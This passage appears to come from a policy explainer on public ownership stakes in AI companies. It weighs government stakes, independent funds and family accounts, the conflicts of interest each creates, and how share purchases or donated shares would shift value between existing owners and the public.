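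Governments already have a similar incentive, since a 21% corporate tax gives them a larger claim on profits than a 5% stake does. But the tax applies to every profitable company, while a stake in OpenAI gives officials a reason to prefer OpenAI to its competitors. Equal stakes in all the large developers would reduce this problem, though newer companies could still be at a disadvantage.

An independent fund with nonvoting shares would better separate the owner from the regulator, but it would give up the control that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. The choice therefore depends on whether the aim is mainly money or power over the companies. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) share the senator's concern about concentrated power but think there are better ways to achieve his goals.

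With individual accounts, families own the shares instead of the government, but this doesn't remove the conflict completely. If tens of millions of families owned AI shares, many voters would have a reason to oppose taxes or safety rules that might lower the share price.

### Who gains if share prices rise?

Anthropic proposed AI shares for the accounts in the same month that it confidentially filed to go public, so it had an interest in the result. If the government gave 200 million adults $1,000 each and they put a tenth of the money into AI companies, they would buy $20 billion of shares, only 1% of the value of a $2 trillion company.

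The effect on the whole stock market could be larger. The economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated in 2021 that each dollar moved into the US stock market from elsewhere raises the market's total value by about five dollars. On that estimate, $200 billion in deposits could add $1 trillion to share values, mostly for people who already own shares. The estimate is disputed, and taxes or borrowing to fund the deposits could take some money back out of the market.

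Existing owners benefit when accounts buy shares, but they lose money when the company donates them. If a $2 trillion company donates new shares so that the public owns 5% of it, the existing owners' stake falls from $2 trillion to $1.9 trillion, and the public receives the other $100 billion. Anthropic's proposal allows for both purchases and donations. The framework suggests funding accounts with AI equity, while Anthropic's web summary mentions expanding what the accounts may hold.
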